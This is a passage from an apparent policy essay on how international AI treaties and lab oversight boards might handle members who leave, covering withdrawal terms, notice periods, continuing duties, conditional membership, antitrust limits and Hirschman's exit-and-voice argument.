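Forethought's plan for "Intelsat for AGI" divides non-member countries into those "in good standing" and those that are not. A country is in good standing if it has not tried to train a model above a set limit (initially 10²⁷ computing operations) without permission, and has not attacked members by hacking or other means.

| | Members | Outsiders in good standing | Other outsiders |
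|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use of the project's models | Yes | Yes, if the project has opened them | No |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promise not to use AI against their sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence on decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Right to buy frontier chips | Yes | No | No |

Under these terms, a country could leave without becoming a danger to the others. It would lose its influence and its supply of the best chips but still have good reason to respect the training limit. A testing board could copy this by letting a lab resign and keep its certificate as long as it continued to submit its models for testing.

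But if outsiders get too much, few countries will want to pay for membership. The members also decide by a two-thirds vote who is in good standing. The United States can block that vote alone, so it could prevent the others from declaring any country, including a close ally, to be in bad standing.

The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. Under the general law of treaties, a country usually can't withdraw from a treaty without such a clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. If it can, it has to give a year's notice. Lawyers could argue either side here, and it seems unwise to leave the question open in a treaty about superhuman AI. The treaty is explicitly an interim arrangement, which definitive terms would replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. That gives an unhappy member a reason to wait, but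 also a date on which a threat to leave would be especially effective, much as 1 January 1966 was for France.

Forethought relies on physical safeguards to deal with a withdrawal by the United States, the member whose departure would matter most. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. If the United States left, it could still seize the data centres on its territory, but the machines might be switched off and the weights unreadable.

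In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss putting controls into the chips themselves. A special processor on each chip could verify how the owner uses it or enforce agreed rules. It might keep enforcing those rules after the owner had left the agreement. But a country could evade the controls by stockpiling ordinary chips, and rival blocs would each worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

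### Notice periods and duties that continue

A notice period delays the gain from leaving without reducing it, and gives the other members time to make an offer, as in the Universal Postal Union dispute. The period can also outlast the government that gave notice. The Paris climate agreement allowed no notice in its first three years and then required one more year. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave, but couldn't do so until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The new president brought the country back within four months. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so the next American withdrawal took only a year.

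The right notice period is hard to choose for AI. If a lab releases a model every three months, a year's notice covers four more models, but two years' notice could bind the lab to tests for a kind of system that no longer exists. A lab could also give notice on the day it joined and keep renewing it, so that it could always leave at once. A charter can prevent this by making an unused notice lapse and barring the lab from giving a new one for some time.

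Some duties continue after a member leaves. FINRA has up to two years after a member's departure to bring a complaint about what it did as a member. The International Criminal Court has a similar rule. The Philippines left the court in March 2019, but in March 2025 the court's judges issued a warrant for former president Rodrigo Duterte over killings that allegedly took place before the withdrawal, and the Philippine authorities arrested him. The Energy Charter Treaty goes further and protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country withdraws.

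The most useful continuing duties for an AI body would probably be narrow. A lab that leaves in the middle of a test could be required to finish it, and to keep reporting incidents with models that the body has already certified. It would also need to keep the body's secret tests confidential. In return, the body would have to protect whatever it had learned about the lab's models.

Companies have an advantage over countries here. Barrett notes that where cooperation among firms is legal, they can put it in a contract that courts can enforce. A lab could agree in advance to pay if it breaks a continuing duty, or leave a deposit. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from one untested model would be difficult to estimate.

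### Commitments that depend on others

A lab may accept 90 days of testing if its rivals do too. A charter can allow for this by making the rule binding only once enough labs have joined, and ending it if too many leave.

In the example with five developers, a clause that required all five would keep everyone in if they believed it, but if one left, the other four would want to start again without that developer. A clause that required two members would be fully credible, but it would keep only two developers in. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than they need to take effect, which suggests that these clauses mainly help countries to start together. Some thresholds are so demanding that the treaty never starts. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, needs 44 named countries to ratify it and has never entered into force.

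These clauses also suit only disputes in which a lab wants its rivals tested but would like to escape the tests itself, because that lab loses if its departure ends the rule. A lab that thinks the rule is too strict would gain by leaving. On the eleven-seat board, a clause that ended the 30-day rule when any lab left would give lab A a veto over the rule.

Proposals for AI treaties also use the word "conditional" in another sense. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose main condition is the level of risk rather than the number of members. Countries would agree to strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit the developers and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

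A treaty that requires a pause only if a certain condition is met should be easier to join, because the pause may never be required. But the temptation to leave would be greatest when a pause began, since a country that carried on alone could get far ahead. Members might also disagree about whether the condition had been met. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe. The treaty could also make the pause bind each country only while the other leading developers paused. Every country would then need a reliable way to check on the others.

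### What competition law allows

Several of these instruments would be straightforward for a government to use but legally risky for a group of competitors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to sell computing power to any lab that left their oversight body, a court might well consider the agreement an illegal boycott.

The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp thinks American courts are unlikely to accept a bare agreement among AI companies to restrain innovation. The companies would choose the pace that maximised their profits, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best pace for everybody else. Courts are far more tolerant of genuine standard-setting bodies, of which the United States has about 600. Members of such a body may agree not to release a product the body has found unsafe. Someone who challenges a standard generally has to show that the body discriminated against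 them or that the conduct as a whole was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

The limits come from cases in which members abused the procedure. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring could be liable for recruiting people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes at its annual meeting. In an earlier case, *Hydrolevel*, an engineering society was itself liable after competitors used false statements to get it to reject a rival's valve. A board that changed its tests to punish a lab for leaving could face similar liability. The board would be safer if it applied the same tests to members and non-members and recorded the technical reasons for each change.

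The labs have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

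Until that guidance exists, membership itself carries a legal risk. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article written by ChatGPT, reports that a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September 2026 over an alleged pact to slow development. A lab could reduce that risk by leaving, as the big American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

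### When leaving is too hard

The table of leaving costs also shows the risk of making exit too costly. If leaving costs the equivalent of 63 days per model, the board can raise the test to 90 days and all four labs will stay, even though they wanted 7 days. With no departures to warn them that the test was too long, the experts and regulators could leave a bad rule in place for years.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known argument for putting up some barriers to leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse ("exit") and trying to improve it from within ("voice"). When leaving is easy, the members who care most may go first, leaving nobody to complain. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the customers most likely to press for better railways had switched to trucks. The state-owned railway could survive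 without their money, so it didn't improve.

Hirschman still wanted members to be able to leave, because an organisation listens more carefully to members who might. Barriers to exit work best when they are high enough that members complain before leaving, but low enough that they can still leave. Hirschman also considered members who can't fully escape an organisation's effects by leaving it. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people educated in public schools. Similarly, a lab that leaves an oversight body still suffers if a rival's untested model causes a disaster, so it may do better to stay and argue.

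The political theorist Brian Barry replied in 1974 that exit and voice are separate choices, so a member can leave noisily or stay in silence. Complaining also has a free-rider problem, since each unhappy member would prefer someone else to do it, though this problem matters less for four labs than for a million railway passengers. Hirschman revised his theory after studying East Germany in 1989, where the flight of thousands to the West encouraged those who remained to protest. The American departure from the International Labour Organization fits this revised view better than the original, because reform came after the loudest critic had left.

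Barriers to exit are easier to defend when members can influence decisions. Four labs that lose every vote by 7 to 4 can speak but have no influence. If they can't leave, the case for proportional vetoes or weights that rise after each defeat becomes much stronger. The charter could also waive the penalty for leaving if the board tightened a rule by more than a set amount after a lab had joined. A lab that joined under a 30-day rule might be free to go if the period rose above 60 days. The waiver would have to count all changes since the lab joined, or the board could avoid triggering it by raising the period in small steps. But the waiver might let labs leave in an emergency, when the board had good reason to double the tests. Requiring labs to keep testing their models after they leave would reduce that danger, though it would also remove most of what they hoped to gain by leaving.

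None of these terms would do much to keep the independent experts, who have no models to release and no market to lose. Their departure could also change the outcome most abruptly. If all three resigned in protest, the board would have four votes for 7 days and four for 90. The two middle numbers would be 7 and 90, and the charter's rule for choosing between them would decide how long every lab had to test. The only real protection is for someone other than the labs and regulators to choose replacements in advance.
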